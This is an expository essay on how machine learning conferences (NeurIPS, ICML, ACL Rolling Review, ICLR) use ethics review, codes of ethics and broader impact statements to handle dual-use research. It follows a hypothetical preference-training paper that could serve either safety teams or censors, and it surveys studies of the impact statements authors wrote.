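# Conference ethics review and broader impact statements as a filter for dual-use machine learning papers

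## How machine learning papers are reviewed and what dual use means

Large machine learning conferences check submitted papers for ethical problems as well as technical merit. This ethics review depends on volunteer reviewers, on what authors write about the effects of their own work, and on the conference's power to reject papers. The practice spread after 2020, when the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, told authors to add a broader impact statement describing the possible good and bad effects of their work on society.

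### From preprint to decision

Suppose three researchers find a cheaper way to train a chatbot to refuse certain requests and want to publish it at NeurIPS. They will probably first post a preprint, a public version that does not wait for peer review, on a site such as arXiv. NeurIPS (2026) allows this in its main track handbook, even when the preprint carries the authors' names, so that they get a public date stamp and other scientists get the work promptly. Reviewers must not go looking for the preprint. Aggressively advertising a paper under review may break the rules, but the method can still circulate months before any reviewer has assessed it.

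Authors submit an anonymous version of the paper with at most nine pages of content, followed by references, any appendices and the paper checklist, a form with set questions about reproducibility, ethics and societal impact. Reviewers bid on papers they would like to read, and a matching system then assigns them. Each paper normally gets three reviews. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who were the NeurIPS program chairs in 2021, report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that 99.7% of that year's submissions had at least three reviews by the time authors first saw them.

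Each reviewer writes an assessment and scores the paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, then gives an overall mark from 1 to 6. A paper with unaddressed ethical considerations cannot get a 6, and NeurIPS gives such considerations as one of its two examples of grounds for a 1. A reviewer can also raise an ethics flag, which sends the paper to ethics reviewers, volunteers who comment on ethical problems separately from the technical reviewers. NeurIPS had 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues, and a fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 641, though the later total may cover more than the main track. Ethics reviewers cannot reject papers, but the authors, the technical reviewers and the area chair all read their comments.

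The area chair recommends a decision on each paper in a group, which averaged about thirteen papers in 2025. Under the 2026 rules, the area chair first writes a provisional summary of the reviews so that the three researchers know which objections matter most. The researchers reply in writing but may not revise the paper. The reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper with them, and afterwards privately among themselves. The area chair writes a final recommendation, and a senior area chair compares it with those of other area chairs. The program chairs, who run the whole review, make the final decision. In 2021 the process took four months.

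Reviewers' scores do not alone determine whether a paper is accepted. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs describe accepting papers that an area chair had strongly supported against the reviewers' judgment, and rejecting highly rated papers after an area chair gave convincing evidence of a flaw the reviewers had missed. The conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions that year (24.52%). It had received 9,467 submissions in 2020. An accepted paper gets an extra page, and its authors can respond to the comments in the final version. Conditional acceptance takes effect only after the authors have made specified changes.

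Whether a paper is accepted depends quite a lot on who reviews it. In 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues chose a tenth of submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the other. Of the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out, the committees disagreed about acceptance on 203, or 23%. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced disagreement on 35%. About half the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. These were judgements of scientific merit, which reviewers have long practice in making, and there is no obvious reason to expect more consistent judgements about a paper's effects on society.

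### What an acceptance is worth

Most sciences publish mainly in journals, but in AI the leading conferences have at least equal standing. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, attribute this to the speed of the field. They add that researchers often need a steady supply of papers at top venues to win and keep funding, which drives up submissions.

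Pressure to publish starts early in a researcher's career. According to *Beyond Journals* (2026), a study of how Hungary evaluates its computer scientists, young researchers need journal articles to get a doctorate and grants at home, but they need papers at highly ranked conferences, preferably as first author, for an international career. The study cites the Technion in Israel, where doctoral candidates must have a first-author paper at a conference in the top class of CORE, a ranking of computer science venues, before defending their thesis. This is one university's rule, but under it a rejection can delay a student's doctorate.

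So a conference has real leverage over authors. It has much less over the information in their paper, which they may already have posted.

### Dual use and four kinds of harm

Research is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. NeurIPS uses the term in its Code of Ethics and reviewer instructions without defining it, and by this plain definition a great deal of machine learning qualifies. For example, a method for recognising objects in photographs can sort medical scans or pick out targets. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the later uses of AI research are notoriously hard to forecast, because one technique may suit a broad range of applications. Calling a paper dual use therefore says little about it unless one also asks who would do the harm and how, and people often conflate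 four different things here.

Some harm happens during the research itself, to participants or to the people whose data the researchers use. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 study of internet censorship that used the browsers of thousands of people around the world to test which websites were reachable, without those people's knowledge or consent. The method is open to objection even if the aim was admirable. Universities address this kind of harm through institutional review boards, which approve studies on human subjects before they begin. NeurIPS also has rules on pay, consent and privacy.

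Accidents are harms that nobody intended. For example, the chatbot that the three researchers trained to refuse dangerous requests might also refuse to answer a nurse who asks about an overdose. Better engineering and testing are the obvious remedies.

Misuse by outsiders is misuse by people the developer never meant to serve, such as a fraudster who clones a voice or someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. Developers can make this kind of misuse harder. NeurIPS tells authors whose models carry a high risk of misuse to release them with safeguards, for example by making users accept a code of conduct before they get access.

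Such access barriers do not prevent harm when a powerful organisation uses a system as intended. The organisation has the legal right to run the system, and the harm falls on the people under its power. For example, a ministry that uses a chatbot to steer citizens away from a forbidden subject has no barrier to bypass, because it sets the conditions of access itself.

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics separates harm in the research process from harm to society, and it divides harm to society by subject (safety, security, discrimination, surveillance and so on) rather than by who causes it. Its item on safety covers injury from a technology's direct application, side effects or misuse, which together include three of the four kinds of harm. Safety and security share a single box on the review form, so a count of papers flagged under it would not show whether the reviewers feared a malfunction, a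 criminal or a government. The item on human rights comes closest to covering harm by powerful users. It strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people rights such as privacy, speech and freedom of conscience. Read literally, that covers much ordinary research on language models.

### Training on human preferences

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, and how to find out when they do not. One widely used method is training on human preferences, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

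A language model fresh from its first round of training continues whatever text it receives, helpfully or not. To change that, developers collect prompts and have the model produce two answers to each. Human raters, usually following a written guideline, mark the better answer. A second model, the reward model, then learns to assign each answer a score r that fits the raters' choices. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

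P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one; if answer A leads by 2 points, the probability that the rater prefers it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

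Suppose one developer wants a chatbot that will not help anyone build a weapon, so it writes a guideline instructing raters to prefer answers that decline such requests. Another developer works under a government that has banned discussion of a past massacre, so it instructs raters to prefer answers that decline to discuss the massacre. Both collect comparisons, fit a reward model with the formula above and adjust the chatbot. The formula includes the difference between two scores but no information about the subject of the answers. If the three researchers' method halves the number of comparisons needed, it does so for both developers. The two projects differ in their guidelines and choice of prompts, which the paper need not include.

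Of the four harms, the first developer is guarding against misuse by outsiders, while the second is an example of a powerful user doing what it intends. The same nine-page paper helps both developers. Its technique is a general steerability method, meaning that it lets whoever trains or runs a model shape the model's behaviour for any purpose. By contrast, a test of whether a model can give useful help with a biological weapon belongs to catastrophe-relevant safety research, which aims mainly to prevent very large harms from AI systems. Such a test seems to offer a censor far less.

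It is unclear whether a conference could tell these contributions apart and act on the difference. One way to act might be differential publication, which means publishing some kinds of research openly and others late, in part or not at all, depending on the expected harm and benefit. Reviewers would have to sort the papers without officially knowing who wrote them, because manuscripts are anonymous, and without knowing who would use the work.

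### Three jobs of review

Prunkl and colleagues complained in 2021 that NeurIPS had explained little about the precise purpose of impact statements, which might be to raise awareness, anticipate effects, encourage reflection or identify unethical research. These possibilities reduce to three functions of ethics review: it can prompt authors to reflect, it can improve the paper, and it can keep the paper out of the conference.

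Each of these would affect the researchers with the cheaper training method differently. They might realise while filling in the checklist that their method would be useful to censors as well as safety teams, and choose another project next year. An ethics reviewer might persuade them to discuss censorship in the paper or to release their code under conditions. Or the program chairs might reject the paper on ethical grounds, which NeurIPS allows in extreme cases regardless of a paper's scientific quality.

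Evidence that review serves one of these purposes is not evidence that it serves another. If authors say in a survey that writing a statement made them think, that is evidence of reflection, but not that any paper changed. A new paragraph on censorship makes a paper more candid, while the method stays just as useful to a censor. A rejection shows that a conference can turn a paper down, but we would have to trace where the paper went next to learn whether the rejection kept the work from anyone. Prunkl and colleagues note that the research is complete by the time of submission, so a conference, unlike a review board or a funder, always steps in afterwards.

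The jobs can also conflict. NeurIPS tells reviewers that they should generally reward authors, not punish them, for being open about possible harm to society, which makes sense if the aim is reflection. But reviewers are supposed to request an ethics review for concerns that would justify rejection if they proved correct, and authors who expect their own admissions to raise such concerns have a reason to admit less.

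In NeurIPS's own example of dual use, a paper fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The people handling the paper may ask the authors to add the discussion to the final version, or they may reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it to another conference.

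## The rules on impact statements, checklists and ethics review, 2020 to 2026

The idea of making authors write about harm predates the NeurIPS requirement. In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) proposed that peer reviewers across computing should insist on it. They had first published the text in 2018 as a blog post for a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. They complained that researchers described only the benefits of new technology, as if medical researchers wrote about what a treatment cures and never about its side effects.

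The proposal would require authors to support their claims about effects, good or bad, with references to research or reputable journalism, perhaps in a short section near the end of the paper. They would have to discuss only "reasonable" impacts. Hecht and colleagues suggested starting with a lenient test, under which authors should address a harm relevant to their paper if it had received significant media coverage. That test would include job losses from driverless cars but miss any harm that journalists had not yet noticed.

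Some papers would presumably do more harm than good, and Hecht and colleagues wanted their authors to describe laws or further technologies that could make the benefits outweigh the harms. If the harms would still be greater, they wanted reviewers of grant proposals to be very critical, since nobody is entitled to public money for research that hurts the public. They thought conferences should still publish the papers, but that universities should count a habit of choosing antisocial projects against researchers in hiring and promotion, somewhat as they do plagiarism. The original proposal therefore used peer review to get authors to be candid, and did not ask reviewers to stop harmful research from being published.

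Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that researchers already make such predictions when they promise benefits in grant applications. They also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, and discouraged it, but thought it was better than not discussing impacts at all. Since peer reviewers don't vet preprints, they hoped journalists would ask the questions a reviewer would.

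### From a required statement to a checklist

NeurIPS brought in a similar requirement two years later. In the conference's *Call For Papers* (2020), the program chairs made the broader impact statement compulsory but did not count it towards the limit of eight content pages. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said that NeurIPS would publish the statements with the papers, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*.

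The chairs also gave themselves the power to reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, which Hecht and colleagues had not asked for. Their two examples were work that introduces or worsens unfair bias and work whose main aim is to hurt people. Reviewers were also asked, under new criteria, to identify possible ethical problems (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020, in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, a workshop at that year's conference).

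*NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that authors writing the first impact statements in 2020 had no public guidelines on which practices or outcomes would count as ethically relevant, although the organisers had shared some with the ethics reviewers. Several groups, including Prunkl and colleagues, had asked for more structure and transparency.

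NeurIPS responded in 2021 with the paper checklist and a public set of ethics guidelines. The drafting committee included three researchers in AI ethics, two legal scholars and two machine learning researchers. The first part of the guidelines covered effects on society, such as whether a method directly facilitates injury to living beings or might cause serious environmental damage. Authors were to comment on the applications they could foresee. The second part covered how researchers do their work, including whether their data contain personal information and whether others can reproduce their results. Bengio and colleagues expected people to disagree about how severe some problems were, and hoped the field would develop precedents.

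NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). The 2021 guidelines had offered points for reflection, but the introduction to the Code describes practices that authors must adopt. Under the version in the 2026 handbook, the conference may investigate a possible violation at any time, even after publication. As penalties, it may revoke a paper's published status, inform the authors' institutions or share the authors' names with sister conferences.

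The Code made the ethical rules stricter on paper, but the requirement to write about broader impacts became looser. Under the 2026 handbook, authors need not include a section titled "broader impacts". They should still consider possible negative effects on society, and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, including in the supplementary material where appropriate. The checklist remains mandatory and does not count towards the page limit. Unlike in 2020, a discussion of harm in the main text does count, so a paragraph about censors takes space that could have gone to another experiment.

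### How a flagged paper moves through review

Suppose the three researchers with the cheaper way of training a chatbot to refuse requests submit their paper to NeurIPS in 2026. They complete the checklist, where answering "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. Technical reviewers then read the paper, and any of them or the area chair can raise an ethics flag.

The review form lists eight kinds of major concern that a reviewer can send to the ethics reviewers, including improper research on human subjects, privacy, discrimination, deception and environmental impact. A worry about censorship would fit best under "Human rights (including surveillance)". If the reviewer sees a clear major concern and needs no expert advice on it, they tick a separate box, explain the problem in the review and take it up with the area chair.

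NeurIPS gives two examples of problems clear enough to need no ethics review: a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, and a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. So if the three researchers never mention censorship, their paper may go to the area chair without any ethics reviewer seeing it. The same could happen if no technical reviewer thinks of censorship, because ethics review happens mainly when someone on the program committee flags a paper.

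If a reviewer flags the paper, it goes to volunteer ethics reviewers. In its call for these reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer to take up to five papers between 6 and 20 July, and set an emergency period from 22 July to 13 August for late requests. The main period overlapped with the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which many of the same people attend.

The 2024 guidelines describe the ethics reviewers' task in more detail. A flag is a claim that an ethical problem exists, and the ethics reviewer must confirm or refute it with reasons. The reviewer also checks whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk, though they need not eliminate it, and may raise new concerns or suggest further safeguards. NeurIPS told ethics reviewers that it expected some flagged papers to raise no ethical problem, and asked them to consider whether a concern depends on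 cultural context and "may not be a worldwide issue". This advice is sensible for an international conference but awkward when the concern is censorship. Governments that restrict speech often defend the restrictions as a matter of local culture, and the guidelines don't help reviewers answer this defense.

Authors see the ethics reviews, without the reviewers' names, during the response period and can reply. The area chair then weighs the ethics comments along with everything else.

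Outsiders learn much less about ethics review than about technical review. NeurIPS publishes the technical reviews, the area chair's summary and the discussion with the authors for every accepted paper, and it gives authors two weeks to opt in to publication if their paper is rejected. To limit authors' exposure, however, it does not publicly label papers as flagged, and it publishes an ethics review of an accepted paper only if the authors agree. This is fair to authors, who may have done nothing wrong, but it makes it hard to build up the precedents that Bengio and colleagues hoped for. A researcher who wants to know how NeurIPS has handled earlier papers on steering chatbots cannot simply look up the ethics reviews.

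### The powers of ethics reviewers

Ethics reviewers advise but do not vote on the outcome. The 2026 call describes the main reviews by technical reviewers, area chairs and program chairs as the "sole decision-making process" for accepting or rejecting papers. Ethics reviewers can therefore recommend conditions on an acceptance but cannot impose them.

The program chairs can themselves reject a submission on ethical grounds in extreme cases, which the call describes as rare situations where the submission has "grossly violated" the Code. NeurIPS says that in past cases authors received substantial guidance and relevant citations, and were invited to revise the paper and resubmit it to the conference. It adds that ethics review is not disciplinary or punitive.

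This fits poorly with the review form, under which any confirmed concern would justify rejection, even if it isn't a gross violation. Suppose an ethics reviewer agrees that a censor could use the three researchers' method and that the researchers should have discussed this use. Under the form's standard the paper should be rejected, but under the call's standard it should probably be accepted with an extra paragraph. The program committee has to choose which standard to apply.

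Technical reviewers may in practice have more power over ethical questions than the ethics reviewers. NeurIPS expects them to assess papers against the Code as well as on technical merit, and unaddressed ethical considerations are grounds for the lowest overall score. NeurIPS tells them on the form not to lower their score before ethics review for a major concern they are also flagging, but a reviewer who sees no need for expert advice can mark the paper down immediately. The paper can then be rejected through ordinary review, without the program chairs using their special power.

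### What the Code forbids and what it discourages

A few of the clauses relevant to dual use in the NeurIPS Code are prohibitions, but most are requests for authors to consider something, disclose it or take precautions.

| Subject | What the Code provides | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal | Prohibition |
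| Illegal activity | NeurIPS prohibits the circulation of work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity | Prohibition |
| Surveillance | Researchers should check local law before collecting or analysing bulk surveillance data; nobody should use surveillance to predict protected characteristics such as race or sexuality, or to endanger anyone's well-being | Instruction, worded as "should" |
| Deception | Researchers should disclose whether others could use their approach for fraud, harassment, impersonating public figures or influencing politics | Duty to disclose |
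| Release of models | Developers should release models with a high risk of misuse or dual use under safeguards that allow controlled use | Proposed precaution |
| Human rights | NeurIPS strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people certain rights | Discouragement |

Whether the weapons clause applies depends on the purpose of the research. It excludes a paper that aims to help a missile kill more people, but not a paper on tracking moving objects from the air whose primary goal is better tracking, even if an army is the most likely customer. The clause is narrower than the 2020 wording, which covered any method or application with a primary purpose of harm or injury.

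The ban on facilitating illegal activity does not specify which country's law applies. If a government has banned discussion of a massacre, a chatbot that refuses to discuss it breaks no law there, but software for bypassing the government's internet filters might. Taken literally, the clause would therefore treat tools for evading censorship more harshly than tools for censoring. Another passage softens this by requiring additional information from authors who could not comply with the law because of human rights violations, such as restrictions on freedom of expression. NeurIPS evidently expects to receive some papers of this kind and to consider their authors' reasons.

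The human-rights clause is the most directly relevant to censorship. It strongly discourages research that *could* be used to deny people the rights to privacy, speech, health, liberty, security, legal personhood, or freedom of conscience or religion. This covers far more research than a test of purpose would. There is no guidance on how likely the abuse has to be, or on how to weigh it against benefits to other people. NeurIPS reserves the right to reject work that violates the Code, but it is unclear whether research that is only discouraged counts as a violation. A reviewer who wanted to stop a paper under this clause would have to persuade the program committee to treat it as more than discouragement.

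The clause on releasing models is more practical because it names steps developers can take. Authors who expose a security weakness should also follow the disclosure procedures of whoever owns the system. But these precautions apply to things that authors can withhold for a time or restrict access to, such as a trained model. The Code has no matching provision for a method described in the paper itself. Instead, it requires every submission to come with enough information for others to reproduce the results, whether through a description, code, data or the model's weights. The three researchers could put their trained chatbot behind a registration form, but they would still have to explain how they trained it.

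### ICML, ACL Rolling Review and ICLR

The other large conferences borrowed from NeurIPS's rules and later diverged from them. ICML kept the separate impact statement that NeurIPS dropped. Its 2026 call for papers requires authors to discuss the potential broader impact of their work in a section at the end of the paper, outside the page limit. If a paper's effects are the well-established ones of advancing machine learning, authors may copy a stock sentence from ICML word for word, stating that the work aims to advance the field and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to think before using this sentence, and warns that it will be apparent if a reviewer later flags the paper.

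The requirement is weak because authors can meet it by copying a statement, but it does record their judgement that nothing needs saying, and an ethics reviewer can ask them why. At ICML, as at NeurIPS, ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but cannot reject it, though the program chairs can in extreme cases. ICML now also publishes the original submission of each accepted paper, so readers can compare it with the final version to see whether the impact statement changed during review.

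ICML's current ethics document, *Research Ethics*, adapts the NeurIPS Code but is less demanding of authors. They should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data. They need not deal comprehensively with some other risks, particularly those from applying general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". ICML's 2025 *Publication Ethics* makes the same allowance.

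ICML's allowance is reasonable for a paper on, say, faster matrix multiplication, where a discussion of impacts could extend to every use of computers. Whether it covers the three researchers' work depends on how a reviewer reads it. Their method is general-purpose, but it is designed to make a chatbot decline certain requests, and a censor would use it for exactly that. This use seems neither unforeseeable nor especially speculative. An author who preferred not to discuss it could still cite the allowance, and ICML gives no example that would settle whether it applies.

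The ICML text is also milder on weapons. It names them as an application directly connected to human rights and asks for a thoughtful discussion of the risks. It contains no ban of its own, but refers readers to the NeurIPS Code for a fuller treatment. Its firmest language makes authors responsible for complying with the European Union's AI Act where it applies. ICML lists eight practices that the Act bans. They include harmful manipulation by deceptive means and the use of biometric data to infer people's political opinions, but not censorship.

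The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover research on language, runs a shared reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. Its reviewers have flagged too many papers for ethics review. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) reports that a "huge majority" of flagged papers arrived without a justification. Reviewers had left the field blank or entered text such as "None" or "No ethical concerns". Many others flagged papers for lacking an ethics section, but that is not a ground for review because the section is optional.

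Alikhani and Prabhakaran tell reviewers not to flag a paper for ethics review just because it uses human annotators or concerns medicine, law or education. A dataset on a sensitive subject such as misinformation may be open to dual use, but that does not automatically call for a full review. Reviewers should point to a specific concern, such as harm to a marginalised community or annotators who had to read traumatic material. If they can already see a problem with consent or copyright, they should usually raise it in their own review.

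These instructions save work, but the standard behind them matters more for dual use. Ethics review at ACL Rolling Review is for issues that carry an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research on language technology. Under that standard, a paper can be useful to a censor and still raise no issue, as long as it is no more useful than other current papers. Training chatbots on human preferences is now an ordinary subject, and a somewhat cheaper way of doing it would hardly fall outside those norms.

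According to ACL's *Ethical review recommendations*, ethics chairs consider flagged papers first and send them to ethics reviewers only if necessary. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, written for its 2025 conference, set a target of at least 150 active ethics reviewers. It required them to finish before area chairs made their final decisions, so that the conference could act on their recommendations.

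The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose rules for its 2027 meeting are the newest, asks authors to write the least. Authors may include an ethics statement of up to one page, but ICLR recommends one only for papers that raise questions under its Code of Ethics. All authors must read the Code and acknowledge it when they submit, and reviewers may raise possible violations.

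ICLR tells readers not to treat the Code as prescriptive, though it reserves the right to reject work that breaches it. The Code does not bar weapons research, but if harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must make sure that the harm is ethically justified. The Code also says that when the interests of different groups conflict, researchers should give more attention and priority to the needs of the less advantaged. Nothing in the other conferences' rules comes as close to addressing whom research serves. Applied seriously, this principle would favour citizens over government ministries, but it is general and has no procedure attached. ICLR meant to review the Code every year, but the document still gives August 2020 as the date of its last review.

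ICLR also rationed its ethics reviewers' time for the 2023 conference, giving priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10 and turning to lower-scoring ones only if they could still be accepted. The aim was to check everything the conference would publish. But ICLR makes all submissions public, whatever the decision. After the deadline, authors can withdraw a paper but cannot delete it, and after decisions ICLR reveals the authors' names on accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers. If ICLR rejected the three researchers' paper because a censor could use the method, anyone, including the censor, could still read it on the conference's reviewing site.

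## What authors wrote in their statements and how they say they wrote it

NeurIPS has made a broader impact statement compulsory only once, in 2020, so most research on such statements concerns that year. Some researchers expected the statements to say nothing of substance. A defender can reply that the text matters less than the thinking an author does while writing it. Reading the statements is a fair test of whether they have substance. Learning how much thought went into them requires asking the authors, because an author may think hard and write two lines, or paste in a whole page without thinking.

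### The statements of 2020

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The median statement had 138 words and the mean was 169, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied the paper introducing OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, and small teams often lack such specialists.

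NeurIPS let authors declare a statement not applicable if their work was very theoretical or general. To find out how many did so, Ashurst and colleagues counted anything over 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter statements themselves. They classed 185 statements, about 10%, as opt-outs. Of these, 45 came from a group of 74 they found ambiguous, so another reader could have put the share anywhere from 7% to 11%. The 60-word rule probably affects the estimate more, because an author could write more than 60 words praising a faster algorithm without mentioning society and still be counted as taking part.

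Opt-out rates varied most by subject area. About 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers opted out, compared with 2% of applications papers and 1% of papers on social aspects of machine learning. The length of statements varied by subject in much the same way. Opt-out rates differed less by type of employer, at 11% for purely academic papers, 9% for mixed ones and 7% for purely industrial ones, though the last figure rests on eight statements. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 words in papers with Chinese affiliations. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that this gap could reflect different attitudes to ethics, the policies of American companies or simply the effort of writing in English.

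Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors discussed harms as readily as benefits. Using WordNet, a database of related words, they counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", excluding negated ones. The average statement contained 4.6 positive terms and 3.6 negative terms, and 80% of statements had at least one negative term. They acknowledge that this is a crude proxy. For example, a sentence warning that the work may have both positive and negative consequences would add one to each count without naming any consequence.

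For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 statements in random order. They sorted passages into themes as they read, stopped when further statements added little new, and then counted how many statements mentioned selected themes. Efficiency came up in 30% of statements, bias and fairness in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. Environmental effects appeared in 10%, and jobs and misleading media in about 6% each.

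Authors often presented an algorithm's efficiency and robustness as good in themselves, without saying who would benefit. "Bias" sometimes meant a statistical error unrelated to discrimination. About 64% of statements mentioned who or what the work might affect, from people with aphasia to a whole field such as healthcare. Suggestions for safe or effective use appeared in 21%.

Some authors wrote only about benefits, and a few said outright that their work could not harm anyone. In 9% of statements, the authors argued that theoretical work has no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 10%, the authors described their work as theoretical but still discussed possible or indirect effects, such as better tools for preventing leaks of private information.

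These shares measure only whether authors mentioned a topic, so a passing clause counts as much as a careful page. One of the three researchers did the coding and the others checked it in meetings, so the results depend a good deal on one reader's judgement.

The requirement seems to have led authors to write text they would not otherwise have written. Nanayakkara and colleagues report that an earlier study by Birhane and colleagues found that influential machine learning papers emphasised accuracy, efficiency and generalisation, while open discussion of benefits or harms to society was "extremely rare". Such discussion was common in the 2020 statements. The samples differ, because influential papers are not typical, and authors could be expected to write about society when a conference told them to. Still, the comparison suggests that the statements added something.

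### After the requirement ended

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the required statement with a checklist question about negative effects on society. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched that year's papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion of the subject in 768 of them, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of papers had included some attempt at a statement.

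The search could have missed discussions that used other words. Liu and colleagues checked a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no such cases, but a sample of twelve cannot rule out a miss rate of about 22%. Even at that rate, fewer than half of the papers would have discussed their effects on society. Authors therefore seem to have written much of what they did in 2020 because they had to. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors also had less room in 2021, because the discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS had added a page to compensate, but authors could use it for anything.

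Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements to see whether authors seemed to think they had any control over harms and whether they accepted responsibility for them.

In 14% of the statements, authors warned that a malicious user could misuse the work, for example to make deepfakes, and in 18% they warned about using it for the wrong task or under the wrong conditions. Liu and colleagues also report that authors blamed biased data or a biased earlier model in 14% of statements, but the 23 statements they count would be 10% of the sample. In about 8%, authors said that theoretical work had no effect on society. Authors discussed positive effects in 36%, although NeurIPS had asked specifically about negative ones. In two statements, they claimed that the good would outweigh the bad.

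Authors rarely said what anyone should do about a harm. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce it, and 2.2%, or five papers, had put one into practice. One of the five presented an approximation that reduced the computing needed to train large models, and therefore the environmental impact. Some proposals were little more than wishes. In one statement, the authors acknowledged that others could use their algorithm to identify and discriminate against minorities, then wrote that somebody should ensure it served no purpose with negative social impacts.

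Many authors passed responsibility to others. They told practitioners to take care when applying a method, usually without explaining how, or left the problem to future work. Other authors argued that their paper raised only the problems common to its subfield. One team working on clustering, which sorts data into groups, wrote that clustering in general raises issues of fairness and privacy, and that they did not expect to add new ones.

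This last argument is often correct. The three researchers with the cheaper way to train a chatbot could truthfully write that censors can already train chatbots on human preferences, and that their paper only lowers the cost. The next team to lower it could write the same. If every team in a subfield writes this, nobody discusses the harm they all contribute to. Liu and colleagues want authors to say whether a harm comes from their own paper or from the whole subfield, and to discuss it either way.

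Liu and colleagues also worry that writing these disclaimers makes authors more convinced that the consequences are not their concern. This is plausible, but showing it would require questioning authors before and after they write the disclaimers, not just reading the texts.

One mitigation in the 2021 sample is directly relevant to alignment research. Its authors suggested collecting data on human preferences and using them to adjust and filter trained agents, to encourage "better alignment with human values". They offered this as a remedy for harm, but it is a general method for steering a system, and a censorship ministry could describe its own project in the same words. In the passage that Liu and colleagues quote, the authors do not specify whose values the system would learn.

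### Ethics sections in language research

ACL gave authors extra space for an optional ethics section, but warned that papers on sensitive data or tasks might be accepted only conditionally if they did not discuss the issues sufficiently. In *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, Benotti and Blackburn (2022) searched for these sections by their titles and found them in 90 of 572 long papers (15.7%) at ACL's 2021 conference and 141 of 604 papers (23.3%) in 2022.

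Benotti and Blackburn read the 90 sections from 2021 and recorded whether each one mentioned benefits, harms, and harms to vulnerable groups, without judging the quality of the discussion. Benefits appeared in 74%, harms in 52%, harms to vulnerable groups in 23%, and none of the three in 20%. Most of the sections in that last group said that the work carried no risks, that crowdworkers had received fair pay, or that a review board had approved the study. Benotti and Blackburn call these sections "disclaimers". They don't object to disclaimers as such, but fear that supervisors will end up teaching students a template.

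Some authors had more to say. One team, whose fairly theoretical paper added knowledge of grammar to language models, admitted that some languages gained more than others and that they could not explain why.

The 48 papers out of 90 that had gone through ethics review had longer sections, averaging 46 lines against 26 for the others. Of the reviewed papers, 69% described harms, against 43% of the others, and 38% discussed vulnerable groups, against 12%. Benefits appeared about equally often in both groups. Benotti and Blackburn think review may help researchers think more deeply about these questions. Reviewers may also have flagged the papers with the most obvious problems, whose authors would have had more harms to describe anyway. Comparing each section before and after review would help separate these explanations, but Benotti and Blackburn worked from the published versions.

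Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of statements from 2025 or 2026, or counted how many ICML papers use the conference's stock sentence saying that no consequence needs highlighting. ICML allows authors to copy the sentence word for word, so a text search would find those who did. The search would miss reworded versions, so the count would be a minimum for how many authors said they had nothing to add.

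### Governments and developers in the statements

To sort papers by whom they empower, a conference would need authors to distinguish between kinds of users, such as fraudsters and government ministries. None of these analyses counted how often authors do this.

| Study | Material | Ill-intentioned users | Governments or the model's own developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashurst and colleagues | 1,898 NeurIPS statements, 2020 | The word "malicious" occurs 113 times | Not coded; the word "surveillance" occurs 79 times |
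| Nanayakkara and colleagues | 300 NeurIPS statements, 2020 | A theme, but without a count | Not coded; surveillance falls under privacy |
| Liu and colleagues | 231 NeurIPS statements, 2021 | 14% of statements | Not coded |
| Benotti and Blackburn | 90 ACL ethics sections, 2021 | Included under harms | Not coded |

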